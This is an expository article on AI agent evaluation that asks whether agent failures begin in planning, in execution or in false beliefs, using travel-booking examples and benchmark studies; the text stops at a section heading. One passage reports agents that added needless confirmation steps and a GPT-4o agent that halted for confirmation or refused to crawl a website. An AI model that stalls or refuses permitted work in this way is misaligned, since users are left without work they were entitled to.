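# Planning errors as a cause of AI agent failure, and how evaluations can reveal them

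## What an agent's plan is, and what a success rate leaves out

An AI agent is a system in which a language model works towards a goal by repeatedly choosing actions, such as a web search or a payment, and reading their results. Agents repair software, operate websites and book travel. A planning error is a fault in the steps an agent plans to take towards its goal, such as a missing step or two steps in the wrong order. An agent may also fail because it carries out a good plan badly or acts on a false belief about the website or computer it is working with. Researchers usually report a success rate, which is the share of test tasks that an agent completes. Each failed run lowers that rate by the same amount, whatever caused the failure.

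The word "agent" has no standard definition. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) notes that OpenAI stresses completing tasks independently for a user, while Anthropic stresses that the model directs its own process and tool use. Both descriptions fit a language model running in a loop.

### The agent loop

Suppose that a user asks an agent to book a return flight and two nights in a hotel for at most $900 in total. The agent first observes, reading the request and any page or tool result in front of it. It then plans, which at this point may mean only choosing the next search. It acts by sending a query or filling in a form. Then it updates its record of what has happened, and the cycle starts again. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar loop and stresses that a failure can start at any stage and grow over later cycles. *AI Agent Systems*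 (Xu, 2026) adds two stages, in which the agent retrieves relevant items from memory before it chooses an action, and a checker validates the proposed action before anything runs.

The scaffold is the software around the model, which supplies the tools, the memory and the loop. A trajectory is the full record of one run, with the agent's reasoning, actions and observations in order. A task's horizon is its length in steps. Wang, Bai and colleagues measure it as the fewest actions an ideal agent would need, so that it isn't confused with the length of a run. Their example task, finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200, has a horizon of eight. An agent that clicks fifty times on that task is struggling, but the horizon is still eight.

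### Written plans and implied plans

A plan is the set of subgoals or actions, with their order and conditions, that an agent intends to use to reach its goal. Execution turns each item into concrete actions that have the intended effect. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (Aghzal, Stein and Yao, 2026) represents the plan as a list of subgoals, such as "filter by price", and treats the clicks and keystrokes that achieve each subgoal as execution. It treats replanning, which means revising a plan after a surprise, as a separate skill. For the trip, a sound plan would be to look up flights and hotels, add up the price of each combination, and pay only once a combination fits the budget.

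Some agents write down a plan before they start. With others, an observer has to infer the plan from their choices. For example, an agent that checks hotel prices before paying for a flight is comparing total trip costs, even if it never wrote that down. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) compared the two arrangements. The baseline agent declared no plan and used ReAct, a common scheme in which the model alternates reasoning with single actions. In the second condition, the model first wrote a plan, which was then given to the same ReAct loop as background text but not enforced.

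The written plans were a poor guide to what the agents did. Across three models and four benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), the share of runs that completed the declared steps in the declared order ranged from 12% to 68%. For plans of more than ten steps, it was never above a third, although some of those groups had very few runs. Not every departure is a mistake. The checker allowed extra actions between steps but required every step it could score, in order, so an agent that sensibly dropped a step after learning something new would count as having broken its plan. Still, an evaluator who grades the written plan may be grading a plan the agent did not follow.

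Plans also differ in when the agent makes them. The model can write the complete plan before it acts, which is holistic planning, or choose the next action or few actions based on the results so far, which is step-wise planning. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests the two separately. In the holistic test, the model receives the request, its instructions and a list of tools, and must return the whole plan with every tool call in a single pass. In the step-wise test, it receives a partly completed trajectory, including tool results, and must supply the next one to three actions.

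A holistic plan has to include conditions ("if no hotel fits, try an earlier flight") because the trip agent has not yet seen the prices. A step-wise planner sees prices as they arrive, but it can choose a purchase that looks good at the time and leaves too little money for the rest of the trip.

### Three failed runs of one task

Suppose only two flights are available for the trip, at $480 and $640, and neither is refundable. The cheapest hotel costs $150 a night, or $300 for the stay. The task is feasible, because the cheaper flight and this hotel cost $780 together. Three agents attempt it, and all fail.

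The flight-first agent plans to buy the most convenient flight and then spend what is left on a hotel. It pays $640 for the flight, finds that the cheapest hotel brings the total to $940, and cannot undo the purchase. The agent followed its plan correctly, but the plan was bad because it spent money on the flight before the agent knew the hotel price. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) describes a similar failure in a real system. A travel agent chose a destination city, then found through its tools that no lodging there offered a private room and allowed parties, as the user required. The paper attributes the failure to a lack of backtracking and replanning. A plan can also be visibly wrong as written. In a case from *TravelEval* (2026), a model reported a total of 2,930 RMB against a budget of 3,000, but the items in its itinerary added up to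 5,420.

The wrong-weekend agent has the sound plan but makes an error in execution. It compares totals and settles on the $480 flight and the $300 hotel, then enters the following weekend's dates in the hotel form. Strong models now rarely make the crudest errors of this type. *COMPASS* (2025), a benchmark of travel booking under constraints, found that frontier models made errors in under 1% of their tool calls, while weaker open models made errors in up to 12%, mostly by making up arguments. A low error rate was not enough for success, because the agent still had to decide what to search for and fit the results together.

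The per-night agent also compares totals, and it types every date correctly. But the hotel site lists prices per night, and the agent assumes they cover the whole stay. It picks a better hotel listed at $250 and calculates a total of $730, but the actual bill is $980. Given the agent's belief about the prices, the plan was reasonable, and the agent carried it out correctly. (An agent's "belief" is a statement about its environment on which its later actions depend.) *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li et al., 2026) describes a real case from a coding test, in which an agent running on GPT-5 had to build a website inside a code repository. At step 2, its command to enter the repository failed without printing an error, and the agent assumed the command had worked. It built the entire site in the wrong folder, and the first error message appeared at step 23.

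*BenchTrace* (2026), a benchmark built from stored agent runs, sorts failures in nearly the same way. It distinguishes strategy failures (flaws in high-level planning), operation failures (incorrect low-level actions), and system failures (caused by the environment or the interface).

All three trips earn zero under an outcome score, which depends only on the final result. TravelPlanner, a benchmark of 1,225 travel requests, gives a "Final Pass" only to an itinerary that is delivered in the right format and meets every commonsense constraint and every hard constraint, such as the budget. *LLM-based Personalized Travel Planner* (2026) shows how much partial success this rule leaves out. In its baseline runs, the itineraries satisfied 89% of the individual commonsense constraints, but only 35% of itineraries satisfied all of them.

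### One score and two unknowns

A small formula makes the loss of information exact. Let *p* be the chance that the agent's plan is sound, and *e* the chance that the agent carries out a plan, given that it is sound. Leave out recovery from errors, and leave out luck, so that an unsound plan always fails. The success rate *S* is then

S = p × e

Take an agent that completes 36% of its tasks. Many pairs of values fit that score, and they call for different repairs.

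| Sound plans (p) | Sound plans carried out (e) | Success rate (S) | S with perfect planning | S with perfect execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Perfect planning would raise the success rate by 4 percentage points for the agent in the top row and by 54 for the agent in the middle row. A developer who knows only the 36% success rate cannot tell which of these agents she has. She can infer that neither chance is below 0.36, since neither can exceed 1. Perfect planning could therefore add anywhere from 0 to 64 points, a range too wide to help her much in deciding what to work on.

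False beliefs add a further problem because the formula has no separate term for them. An evaluator who judges plans against the facts will call the per-night agent's plan unsound, so the run lowers *p*, while one who judges plans against the agent's beliefs will call it sound, so the run lowers *e*. Two careful evaluators could therefore report different rates of planning error from the same trajectories.

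Several research groups objected in 2026 that an agent's final score mixes together several factors. Oota and colleagues observe that it does not distinguish an agent that strays from its plan from one that follows a plan unsuited to the task. Sun and colleagues add unstable environments and recovery to these factors. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) advises evaluators to check properties of the plan itself, such as whether each action is possible when the agent takes it. Separating these factors requires at least one more measurement, such as the same agent's success rate when it starts from a plan that a person has already checked.

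### What recovery and luck do to the formula

Real agents do recover, and some succeed by accident. Let *r* be the chance that an agent with a sound plan repairs a slip in carrying it out, and let *q* be the chance that a run with an unsound plan succeeds anyway, through replanning or luck. Then

S = p × [e + (1 − e) × r] + (1 − p) × q

With four unknowns, the score constrains very little. Suppose that only a fifth of plans are sound (*p* = 0.2), with *e* = 0.6, *r* = 0.5 and *q* = 0.25. Sound plans contribute 0.16 and unsound ones 0.20, so *S* is again 0.36. The score no longer sets a lower limit on *p*, and more than half of this agent's successes began with an unsound plan.

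The evidence suggests that recovery from errors is too common to leave out of an evaluation. Zhao and colleagues examined 610 successful runs on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, by agents that each used one of seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. In 71% of those runs, the agent made at least one error and recovered from it. A high success rate may therefore reflect good recovery as much as good planning.

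Lucky successes are harder to measure. *AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) classed 10.7% of 1,136 passing runs on real software bugs as "lucky passes", with rates from 0.5% to 23.2% depending on the model. The label covers blind retries, missing checks and work done in a muddled order, and it depends on a cut-off in a quality score. It shows that the agent worked badly and still passed, but does not establish that its plan was unsound. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) gives more direct evidence of accidental success. In customer-service tests that include airline bookings, it reports some successes that occurred only because of quirks in the simulator. The paper gives no reason to think that such accidents affect all agents equally, so they may distort comparisons between agents as well as overall success rates.

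### Errors, failures and their causes

Agents can recover from mistakes, so researchers need to distinguish errors from failures. An error is a faulty step, which the agent may still correct, and a failure is a run that ends without meeting the goal. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses more precise terms from the engineering of reliable computers. In that scheme, a fault is the suspected cause of an error, an error is a deviation in the system's state, and a failure occurs when the system does not deliver what it was supposed to.

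The decisive error is the one that determines the eventual failure. It may not be the first error in the run, and an analyst can identify it only in hindsight. Definitions otherwise differ. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) uses a counterfactual test, in which an error is decisive if replacing the mistaken action with a correct one and letting the run continue from there turns the failure into a success. If several errors pass the test, the earliest is the decisive one. *EmbodiedLab* (2026), a benchmark of laboratory tasks for robots, defines the decisive error as the earliest uncorrected error after which the run can no longer succeed.

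These tests can pick different steps. For the flight-first agent, the counterfactual test picks the step where the agent wrote its plan, since a better plan would have prevented the failure. The EmbodiedLab rule picks the purchase of the $640 ticket, since the agent could still have changed the plan until then. Zhao and colleagues avoid choosing between them by recording both the decisive error and the later "lock-in", after which they saw no recovery. In half of their failed runs, the two were at most one step apart.

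The study by Wang, Wen and colleagues shows how much such choices matter in practice. They used a language model to trace 88 failed runs back to the earliest step that set off the failure. In 37 of them, that step came before the one human annotators had marked as decisive. The figure is rough because it relies on a single reading of each run by the model.

The root cause is the reason the agent made the decisive error. An agent might book a hotel that breaks the budget because it added wrongly, lost track of the user's limit during a long run, or mistook a nightly rate for the total, and each cause calls for a different remedy. Wang, Bai and colleagues argue that if a planning failure stems from a forgotten constraint, a tool that tracks constraints may help more than further training in planning. Usage of this term also varies. *HPFA* (2026), a method for diagnosing failed reasoning, uses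 "root cause" for the earliest step whose replacement could make the run succeed, which is close to what others call the decisive error.

### Where failures begin: three views

Researchers hold three competing views about where agent failures begin. The first is that they begin in the plan. Wang, Bai and colleagues studied more than 3,100 trajectories and report that planning errors, along with memory problems, become dominant as tasks grow longer, and that early planning errors affect everything that follows. The second is that execution is the bottleneck. Aghzal and colleagues found that web agents working from good subgoals still often failed to turn them into the right actions on the page. The third is that failures start with false beliefs, lost information and faulty software. Zhao and colleagues attribute 58% of the decisive errors in 1,184 failed coding runs to agents misusing information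 available to them, most often by making an assumption they never checked.

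## The case that failures begin in the plan

The argument for blaming the plan is that an agent plans before it acts, so a mistake in the plan affects every step that relies on it. Better execution does not help. The flight-first agent carried out its plan correctly and still ran out of money for the hotel. An execution error often affects only one step, and the agent can correct it once an error message appears.

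Some planning errors also make recovery impossible. Wang, Bai and colleagues give the example of an agent that performs each action correctly but in the wrong order, deleting a database backup before it has finished moving the data. When the move fails, the agent has no backup to restore.

The damage from a planning error can stay hidden for many steps. *Error Trace Regression*, which proposes a statistical method for finding the step where a run went wrong, gives an illustration, not a measurement, in which a planning error at step 3 corrupts the next fifty steps before anything visibly fails. *Aegis* (2025) looked for the first subtask that the agent failed in each of 142 failed runs, on the grounds that an early mistake, such as retrieving the wrong data, makes all the later steps incorrect. Because this method assumes that later steps inherit the error, its results are not evidence that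 they do.

*ASPERA* (Coca, Gaynor and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to a test, with an experiment on a simulated office assistant. It uses 250 requests written with the help of a language model, such as scheduling a monthly meeting that skips the manager's holidays. The tested model answers each request by writing a short program from a library of functions and data types. In one condition, it saw the documentation for the whole library. In another, it first had to go through the library and pick the items it expected to need, then write the program with the documentation for only those items.

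o1, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024, completed 72.8% of the requests when it had the full documentation and 28.4% when it had to choose first. The prompt included one worked example in both cases. When o1 had to choose, it picked only 67% of the items that the reference solutions used. The comparison is a little unfair to o1, because the library it searched also contained modules that no task needed, and because o1, unlike most agents, could not go back for something it had missed. Still, the result shows how much a bad early decision can reduce an agent's success when later steps depend on it.

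Results from customer service suggest that agents fail more often at making decisions than at carrying out routine actions. *PROOF-Gen* (2026) examined 834 runs on τ²-bench, a set of simulated airline, retail and telecom conversations, of which 473 failed. In 67% of the failed runs, the agent made more than half of the required tool calls correctly, but only 7% left the environment in the right state. Typically the agent handled the routine operations, then missed one action at a decision point that depended on earlier events. This is weaker evidence that errors come early, because the missed action followed a series of correct ones and the agent may have missed it because it forgot something.

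### How HORIZON makes tasks longer

The main evidence for the planning view comes from HORIZON, a benchmark that Wang, Bai and colleagues built to test how agents perform as tasks grow longer. They began with short tasks that agents could already do. For websites and operating systems, they kept only tasks that GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, completed every time in a baseline run. They then lengthened the tasks in two ways.

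Depth extension inserts necessary steps between the existing ones. If the original task needs at least *H*(base) actions, the task at extension level *s* needs

H(s) = H(base) + Δ(s)

where Δ grows with *s*. In an operating-system task, each level typically adds one or two permission checks. In a database task, it may add two or three filtering operations.

Breadth extension joins *s* separate tasks into one, so that

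H(s) = H₁ + H₂ + … + Hₛ + ε(s)

where ε covers the extra actions needed to switch between goals and to check that work on one has not disturbed another. One web task of this type asked what customers thought of a brush, how much the latest cancelled order had cost, and how much the latest pending order had cost.

The study lengthened operating-system and database tasks by adding depth, and web and robot tasks by adding breadth. In the robot tasks, two simulated arms moved coloured cubes. GPT-5-mini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 produced 3,132 runs in total.

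In all four domains, success held steady or declined slowly at first as tasks got longer, then fell sharply. Success dropped sharply on web tasks after they were lengthened only slightly, but later on operating-system and database tasks. On the robot tasks, GPT-5-mini's success rate fell from 92.6% at the shortest length to 40.7%, 25.9% and then 7.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 96.3% to 3.7%.

Independent slips almost certainly don't explain such a large fall. If GPT-5-mini had a 92.6% chance of completing each subtask, regardless of the others in the task, its chance of completing *n* of them would be 0.926 to the power *n*. It would take about twelve subtasks to bring that down to 40.7%, and about 34 to reach 7.4%. The extension level is the number of subtasks in a task, and the robot had only three cubes, so the tasks were almost certainly much shorter than that. Combining the subtasks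 must have made them harder. Poor planning would explain this, but so would a forgotten goal or a cube knocked out of place. Choosing between these explanations requires looking at the failed runs.

### Planning's share of the failures

The authors sorted failed runs into seven categories:

- **Environment:** the environment changes or misbehaves, or the agent does not notice a change.
- **Instruction:** the request is unclear, or the agent misses part of it.
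- **Planning error:** the agent chooses wrong steps or a wrong action.
- **History error accumulation:** the agent carries a small early mistake forward.
- **Memory limitation:** information no longer fits in the text that the model can read at once.
- **Catastrophic forgetting:** the agent stops applying an earlier instruction or piece of knowledge, even if it is still in that text.
- **False assumption:** the agent acts on something it never checked.

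People developed the categories, and an LLM judge (a language model used as a grader) applied them to the failed runs. Planning error was the most common label in every domain.

| Domain | Runs | Success rate | Failed runs | Failures labelled planning error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web | 767 | 24.1% | 582 | 74.9% |
| Operating system | 2,146 | 40.3% | 1,282 | 36.7% |
| Database | 84 | 36.9% | 53 | 79.3% |
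| Robot | 135 | 42.2% | 78 | 94.9% |

It was also the most common label for each model, accounting for 64.9% of GPT-5-mini's 1,145 failures and 46.5% of Claude Sonnet 4's 850. The paper's figures for the overall share are slightly inconsistent. Weighting the two models' rates by their number of failures gives 57%, while weighting the four domains' rates the same way gives 51%, although both should describe the same 1,995 failures.

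The paper also reports a larger figure, 72.5%, for what it calls process-level risks, which combine planning errors with environment, instruction and accumulated-history errors. The other three categories, called design-level risks, make up 27.5% of failures in the main text, but the appendix's figures for the two models imply about 15%. The main text also says its breakdown covers more than 3,100 failed runs, whereas the appendix counts 3,132 runs, of which 1,995 failed. Planning errors remain the largest category despite these discrepancies, but the exact percentages are unreliable.

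The paper's claim about memory, which names catastrophic forgetting alongside planning as a dominant bottleneck, is weaker. Memory limitation, catastrophic forgetting and false assumption together account for only 6.6% of Claude Sonnet 4's failures. For GPT-5-mini the total is 20.8%, but memory limitation alone makes up 18.3 points of that, which leaves at most 2.5% for forgetting. By the judge's labels, forgetting was rare in both models, and limited memory was a serious problem only for GPT-5-mini.

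HORIZON's boldest claim is that planning and memory errors become dominant as tasks grow longer. Showing this would require each error category's share of failures at each task length. The paper pools all lengths and breaks failures down by domain and by model. Its data therefore show that planning error was the most common label for failures on the lengthened tasks, but not whether its share rose with length.

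### What HORIZON counts as a planning error

HORIZON's planning category is broader than its name suggests. It consists of sub-plan errors and action errors. In a sub-plan error, the agent breaks the goal into the wrong steps, leaves one out or puts them in a bad order. In an action error, the agent picks or performs a wrong action "despite having an appropriate high-level plan". Action errors include syntax errors and wrong command options, which most researchers would call execution errors. The paper does not report how many of these there were, so planning in the narrow sense could account for far less than half of the failures.

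Even with the full record of a run, a bad plan can be hard to tell from a wrong action. In one of the paper's planning examples, a web agent that needed to show all customers opened the right page and then clicked "Export" because it reasoned that exporting the list would show it. An evaluator could call that a bad plan or a wrong click. The categories also overlap, since HORIZON's definition of a false assumption includes faulty loops and stopping too early, which look like planning errors.

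The way each domain works also affects the labels. In the robot tasks, the model writes a complete plan from a short list of permitted movements before the simulator runs any of it. Nearly every mistake the model can make there is a mistake in the plan, so the 94.9% is weak evidence about agents that can react to what they see. In the operating-system tasks, the agent reads the result of each command before it issues the next, and planning errors make up the smallest share of failures among the four domains. Claude Sonnet 4's failures on those tasks include 44.3% environment errors and 23.4% instruction errors, which leaves at most 32.3% for planning. But writing the plan in advance can't explain the whole pattern, because web agents also act one step at a time, and planning errors make up more than 72% of failures for both models there.

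The judge's reliability was measured with Cohen's kappa (κ), which is 0 when two labellers agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Two human experts reached 0.61 on 40 failed runs, while the judge reached 0.84 against one human annotator, also on 40 runs. The judge therefore matched one person's labels more closely than two people matched each other, which may mean that it reproduced that person's way of drawing the boundaries between categories. Forty runs are also only 2% of the failures, or about six per category if they were evenly spread.

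According to the paper, one failure can belong to several categories, but its process-level and design-level shares add up to exactly 100%, which implies one label per run. When a forgotten constraint leads to a bad plan, the judge has to label the failure as either forgetting or planning, and the total for planning depends on that choice. A test that scores written plans before anything runs, such as Agent Planning Benchmark, avoids much of this problem.

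### What people found in 104 failed runs

In *Exploring Autonomous Agents*, Lu, Li and Huo (2025) gave 34 tasks in web crawling, data analysis and file handling to three agent frameworks (TaskWeaver, MetaGPT and AutoGen). Each framework ran on both GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini, and 104 of the 204 runs failed. The three researchers read the logs themselves and sorted 19 causes of failure into task planning, task execution and response generation.

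In these frameworks, a planner breaks the request into subtasks and passes them to a separate code generator, so planning and execution leave separate records. The paper reports plans with illogical steps, plans that repeated a failed subtask indefinitely, and plans that required more than the code generator could do. It argues that the planner largely determines whether the whole system succeeds. However, it ranks causes within each phase but does not identify which phase caused the most failures.

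The most common planning failure in the paper differs from the kind that the planning view emphasises. A user asked an agent to check for a linear relationship in some data. The planner added a needless step, asking the user to confirm that it should use linear analysis, and the run stopped before any later step could inherit a wrong decision. The paper also reports a similar problem in GPT-4o, which sometimes produced a valid plan and then halted to request confirmation or refused to crawl a website. This may help explain why GPT-4o completed 46 of its 102 runs while the smaller model completed 54.

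A third case shows how the division into phases can understate planning errors. An agent looked up a column in a table and got an error because the column's name contained an extra space. It then tried to retrieve the whole row, which also failed, and it kept failing until it reached the limit on attempts. The paper uses this case to illustrate errors in response generation, a category that includes running out of attempts. But the agent needed a revised plan, and the paper's planning category includes repeating failed subtasks without learning from them.

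The study also suggests that agents can often repair their early mistakes. With TaskWeaver, no task succeeded within two iterations, success rose quickly between the third and the tenth, and further iterations added little. Anyone who traces a failure to the plan therefore also has to explain why the agent did not replan.

### Whether planning errors remain as execution improves

The planning view makes a prediction about better models. If they become more careful at carrying out steps, planning errors should make up a growing share of the failures that remain. The formula S = p × e shows why. Leaving out recovery and luck, a fraction 1 − *p* of all runs fail because of a bad plan, so planning's share of the failures is

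(1 − p) / (1 − p × e)

Suppose that 70% of an agent's plans are sound. In 200 runs, 60 fail because of the plan. If the agent carries out 60% of its sound plans correctly, another 56 runs fail in execution, and planning errors cause 52% of the failures. If it carries out 95% of them correctly, only 7 runs fail in execution, and planning errors cause 90% of the failures, although the agent plans as well as before. A rising share of planning errors can therefore result from better execution.

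ASPERA (Coca and colleagues) offers a partial test by separating three kinds of error: execution errors, in which the program crashes; task-completion errors, in which it runs but does the wrong thing; and handback errors, in which the assistant wrongly returns the request to the user. Among both OpenAI and Google models, crashes made up a smaller share of the stronger models' errors, and the other two kinds made up a larger share. With full documentation and five worked examples, the OpenAI models' success rates ranged from 10.8% for GPT-3.5-turbo to 80.1% for o1.

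The shift is in the proportions of each kind of error. GPT-3.5-turbo failed about 223 of the 250 requests and o1 failed about 50, so even if almost all of o1's failures were errors of substance, it could have made fewer of them than GPT-3.5-turbo.

Crashes also hid deeper errors. After crashing programs were fixed by hand, only about 48% of GPT-4o's and about 25% of GPT-3.5-turbo's did what the user had asked. The rest would have failed even with flawless execution. An analyst who stopped at the first error message would have counted them as execution failures and missed the deeper error.

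It is less clear that these deeper problems were planning errors. When an assistant was asked which of two colleagues had more holiday next month, it added up all their holidays regardless of the month. When asked to move meetings to the next day, it copied them and left the originals in place. ASPERA attributes task-completion errors to a failure to understand some nuance of the request. The holiday case could count as an instruction error under HORIZON's scheme. ASPERA's evidence, which covers models from 2024 and earlier, supports a shift from crashes towards errors of judgement, only some of which are planning errors.

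### Larger collections of failures

Newer and larger studies do not clearly support the view that failures begin in the plan. *TRACE*, by Roy Chowdhury, Acikgoz and colleagues, analysed around 10,000 trajectories from seven models, including GPT-5.4 Mini and Kimi-K2.5, on four benchmarks. It divides failures into action–plan failures, monitoring failures and outcome-evaluation failures. Because the first category combines plans with actions, its total cannot show whether an agent planned badly or acted badly. The other two concern how well the agent tracks its progress and judges its result. *TRACE* links the recurring patterns to skills such as self-correction and tracking the state of the task, and recommends training with feedback on each step. It emphasises what agents do after planning at least as much as the plan itself.

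*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviews 27 papers covering 19 benchmarks. It finds that failures compound nonlinearly as tasks grow longer and that good performance on subtasks does not reliably lead to success on the whole task, which agrees with HORIZON's curves. But planning is only one of its six clusters of failure, and the decline caused by accumulating context is another. An early decisive error also need not be a planning error. The coding agent that built its website in the wrong folder went wrong at step 2, when it assumed a command had worked.

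### Whether stronger models would be enough

Wang, Bai and colleagues conclude from HORIZON that stronger base models alone are unlikely to solve the problem. They argue that developers should also add methods for dividing goals into subgoals, checking plans during a run and keeping track of constraints. One reason they give is that different models' success rates converge towards low values once tasks become long enough.

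That convergence is weak evidence about stronger models. When two agents both fail almost every task, their scores must be close even if their abilities differ. A better model might collapse only on longer tasks, but comparing the two at lengths where both have already collapsed would not show this. HORIZON also compared only two models, both from 2025 and from different companies, rather than weaker and stronger models from one family.

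ASPERA compared models of different strength from one company, and its results give some reason to expect stronger models to do better. GPT-4o completed 47% of ten requests that involved scheduling under constraints, and o1 completed 87%. On ten requests that called for advanced problem solving, the figures were 27% and 57%. The samples are small, and each request needed one program rather than a long series of actions, but o1's largest gains came on requests that needed several dependent decisions or close attention to instructions. Its programs also had more planning steps, an average of 9.2 compared with 5.4 for GPT-4o.

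Developers cannot count on the software around the model either, since Albayaydh and colleagues found that additional scaffolding does not consistently improve reliability. Researchers could run HORIZON's tasks on successive models from one family, with and without a plan checker, to measure how far a newer model and a plan checker each move the task length at which success collapses.

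## The case that execution is the bottleneck

The main argument for blaming execution is that an agent given a good plan often still fails. The evidence for blaming the plan in HORIZON relied on a judge to decide after each failure whether planning was at fault. Giving the agent a sound plan avoids that judgement, because any remaining failure must have another cause. In the formula S = p × e, a sound plan sets *p* to 1, so the success rate directly measures *e*. The argument works only if the supplied plan is sound and leaves the agent no planning of its own to do.

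### Web agents with human plans

Aghzal and colleagues ran this test on 104 tasks from Mind2Web-Live, a benchmark in which agents work on real websites. Their main model was gpt-5-nano, the smallest of OpenAI's 2025 GPT-5 models. They tested planning, execution and replanning separately. For replanning, the model read the record of a failed attempt before it wrote a new plan.

The human plans came from experts who had marked the points that a successful run on each website must pass through. gpt-5-nano turned these marks into short instructions, and the researchers corrected them by hand. One task was to find the deals at the Great Escape, a Six Flags amusement park. Its two-step human plan was to go to the park's page and then to its ticket store.

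With human plans, gpt-5-nano completed every subgoal in 38.5% of the plans and succeeded at 36.4% of the tasks. Two models of similar cost, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, succeeded at 29.2% and 17.3%. If the human plans were sound, bad planning at the level of subgoals caused none of these failures.

### Plain-language plans and PDDL plans

The researchers also had the model write its own plans, in plain language and in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a formal notation from 1998 that lets a computer program check or produce plans. PDDL describes each action by its preconditions, which must be true before the action, and its effects, which are true afterwards. For the trip to a hotel, the action "pay for the flight" might have the precondition that the agent has found a flight and a hotel that together fit the budget, and the effect that the flight is booked.

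To check a plan, a program starts with the facts that are true at the outset and goes through the actions in order. At each action, it checks whether the preconditions are among the current facts, then updates the facts with the action's effects. The plan is valid if every action's preconditions hold when the program reaches that action and the goal is true at the end. This check would reject the flight-first agent's plan, which pays for the flight before looking at hotels.

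In the web study, PDDL served more as a format for writing plans than as a way to check them. gpt-5-nano wrote the plan first and then defined its actions, following an instruction to make the definitions consistent with the plan. A plan written this way can be valid under those definitions and still be wrong about the website.

The PDDL plans were nonetheless shorter and closer to the human ones:

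| | Human plan | Plain-language plan | PDDL plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of subgoals | 3.04 | 5.51 | 4.39 |
| Average number of actions | 7.08 | 11.94 | 8.89 |
| Human steps with an exact match | – | 60.6% | 67.7% |
| Human steps split into several | – | 29.5% | 22.7% |
| Human steps missing | – | 4.2% | 2.2% |
| Model's steps that match no human step | – | 29.4% | 15.4% |

The model rarely left out a step that the experts considered necessary. More often, it added steps or specified details that were not yet available. Agents did slightly worse with PDDL plans than with human plans, and worse still with plain-language plans. The plan therefore made some difference, but even with human plans, agents failed to complete almost two thirds of the tasks.

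### What the agents did wrong

About 34% of gpt-5-nano's actions left the page unchanged, although some of these may have been legitimate actions that saved information for later. When it jumped directly to a web address, the address did not exist 32% of the time. In 10.4% of its failures, it performed the same action more than three times. On the Six Flags site, it tried to choose the park from a drop-down menu and got an error, then reopened the menu and made the same choice twice more, with the same result. On another site, it was supposed to filter by the safety department but clicked a button labelled "Safety", which opened a page about the company's safety practices.

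The format of the agent's commands also mattered. When gpt-5-nano had to write out each action and its target in full, 34% of its actions were invalid. When it picked from a numbered list of valid actions, only 2% were invalid. A developer can therefore reduce one kind of execution error by changing only the scaffold. Picking from a list does not ensure a good choice, however, and Aghzal and colleagues found that an uncertain model tended to pick arbitrarily.

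### Whether the failures were failures of execution

gpt-5-nano also graded the results, for its own runs and for those of the other two models. The researchers checked 50 of its verdicts on subgoals and 50 on whole tasks, and agreed with 82% and 86% of them. The plan completion rate suffers more from grading errors because it combines several verdicts. For a plan with three subgoals, the judge would get all three right only 55% of the time (0.82³) if its errors were independent. The task success rate is sturdier. Even if every wrong verdict had gone against the agent, its true success rate with human plans would be only about 50%.

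A bigger difficulty is that the line between planning and execution is hard to draw. Human plans had three subgoals on average, but an agent needed about seven actions to carry one out. Choosing those actions means deciding where to look and in what order, and the paper's own heading for the executor's prompts is "Low-level Planning". HORIZON's planning category includes wrong actions, so its judge could have labelled many mistakes in these choices as planning errors. That may explain much of the conflict between the two studies.

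Some failures may have had neither cause. The websites were live, so the human plan may no longer have worked if a page had changed since the experts marked it. The agents also read each page as text, and the study did not include models that can see a page's layout.

All three models were small, so the results may be weak evidence about stronger ones. *Plan-and-Patch*, an October 2026 study of planning models, offers some evidence on this point. It gave the same stored plans to two executors in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, completed 44.0% to 67.9% of the tasks, depending on which model wrote the plan and in what format. Anthropic's Sonnet 5 completed about 95% to 96% with every set of plans. In TextCraft, a text game about crafting items, Qwen3-8B completed 63% to 78% of the tasks and Sonnet 5 completed 94% to 96%.

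Most of Qwen3-8B's failures therefore began with plans that a stronger model could use successfully. This supports the view that execution is the bottleneck for small models, but also suggests that the bottleneck may disappear as models improve, at least in simple environments. The comparison doesn't show that the plans were sound, because Sonnet 5 may have repaired or ignored their bad steps. Separating the effect of the plan from that of the executor requires testing more combinations of planners and executors.

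The way the plan was written also affected the small model's success. On ALFWorld, Qwen3-8B succeeded 61.9% of the time with one planner's prose plans, up from 44.0% with plans in a more rigid format. *Does The Way You Plan Matter?* (2026) tested four plan formats on 158 hard web tasks and also reports that both the format and the model writing the plan affected success. An executor's failure rate therefore depends partly on the plans it receives.

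### Plans written after a failed attempt

gpt-5-nano's success rate and its rate of completed subgoals both rose substantially after one round of replanning. Yet the new plans were less like the human ones. The share of human steps with an exact match fell from 60.6% to 56.1% for plain-language plans and from 67.7% to 59.0% for PDDL plans. In the PDDL plans, the share of missing steps rose from 2.2% to 14.5%.

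Part of this drop may be an artefact of the prompt. The model was prompted to list only the remaining steps if it kept its old plan, so a new plan could omit a human step because the agent had already completed it. Part of the gain may come from having a second attempt, since the study compared replanning with no replanning.

Even so, the result counts against blaming execution alone. The same executor did better with a new plan, which suggests that better planning could have prevented some of the earlier failures. The agent wrote its first plan after seeing only the home page, so it could not know whether the Six Flags site had a separate page for deals, or that the menu for choosing a park would reject its choice. Aghzal and colleagues conclude that exploring a site first leads to plans that are easier to carry out. If so, a plan's quality depends on the planner's knowledge of the environment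 as well as its reasoning, and similarity to a human plan is a poor measure of that quality.

### Measuring execution alone

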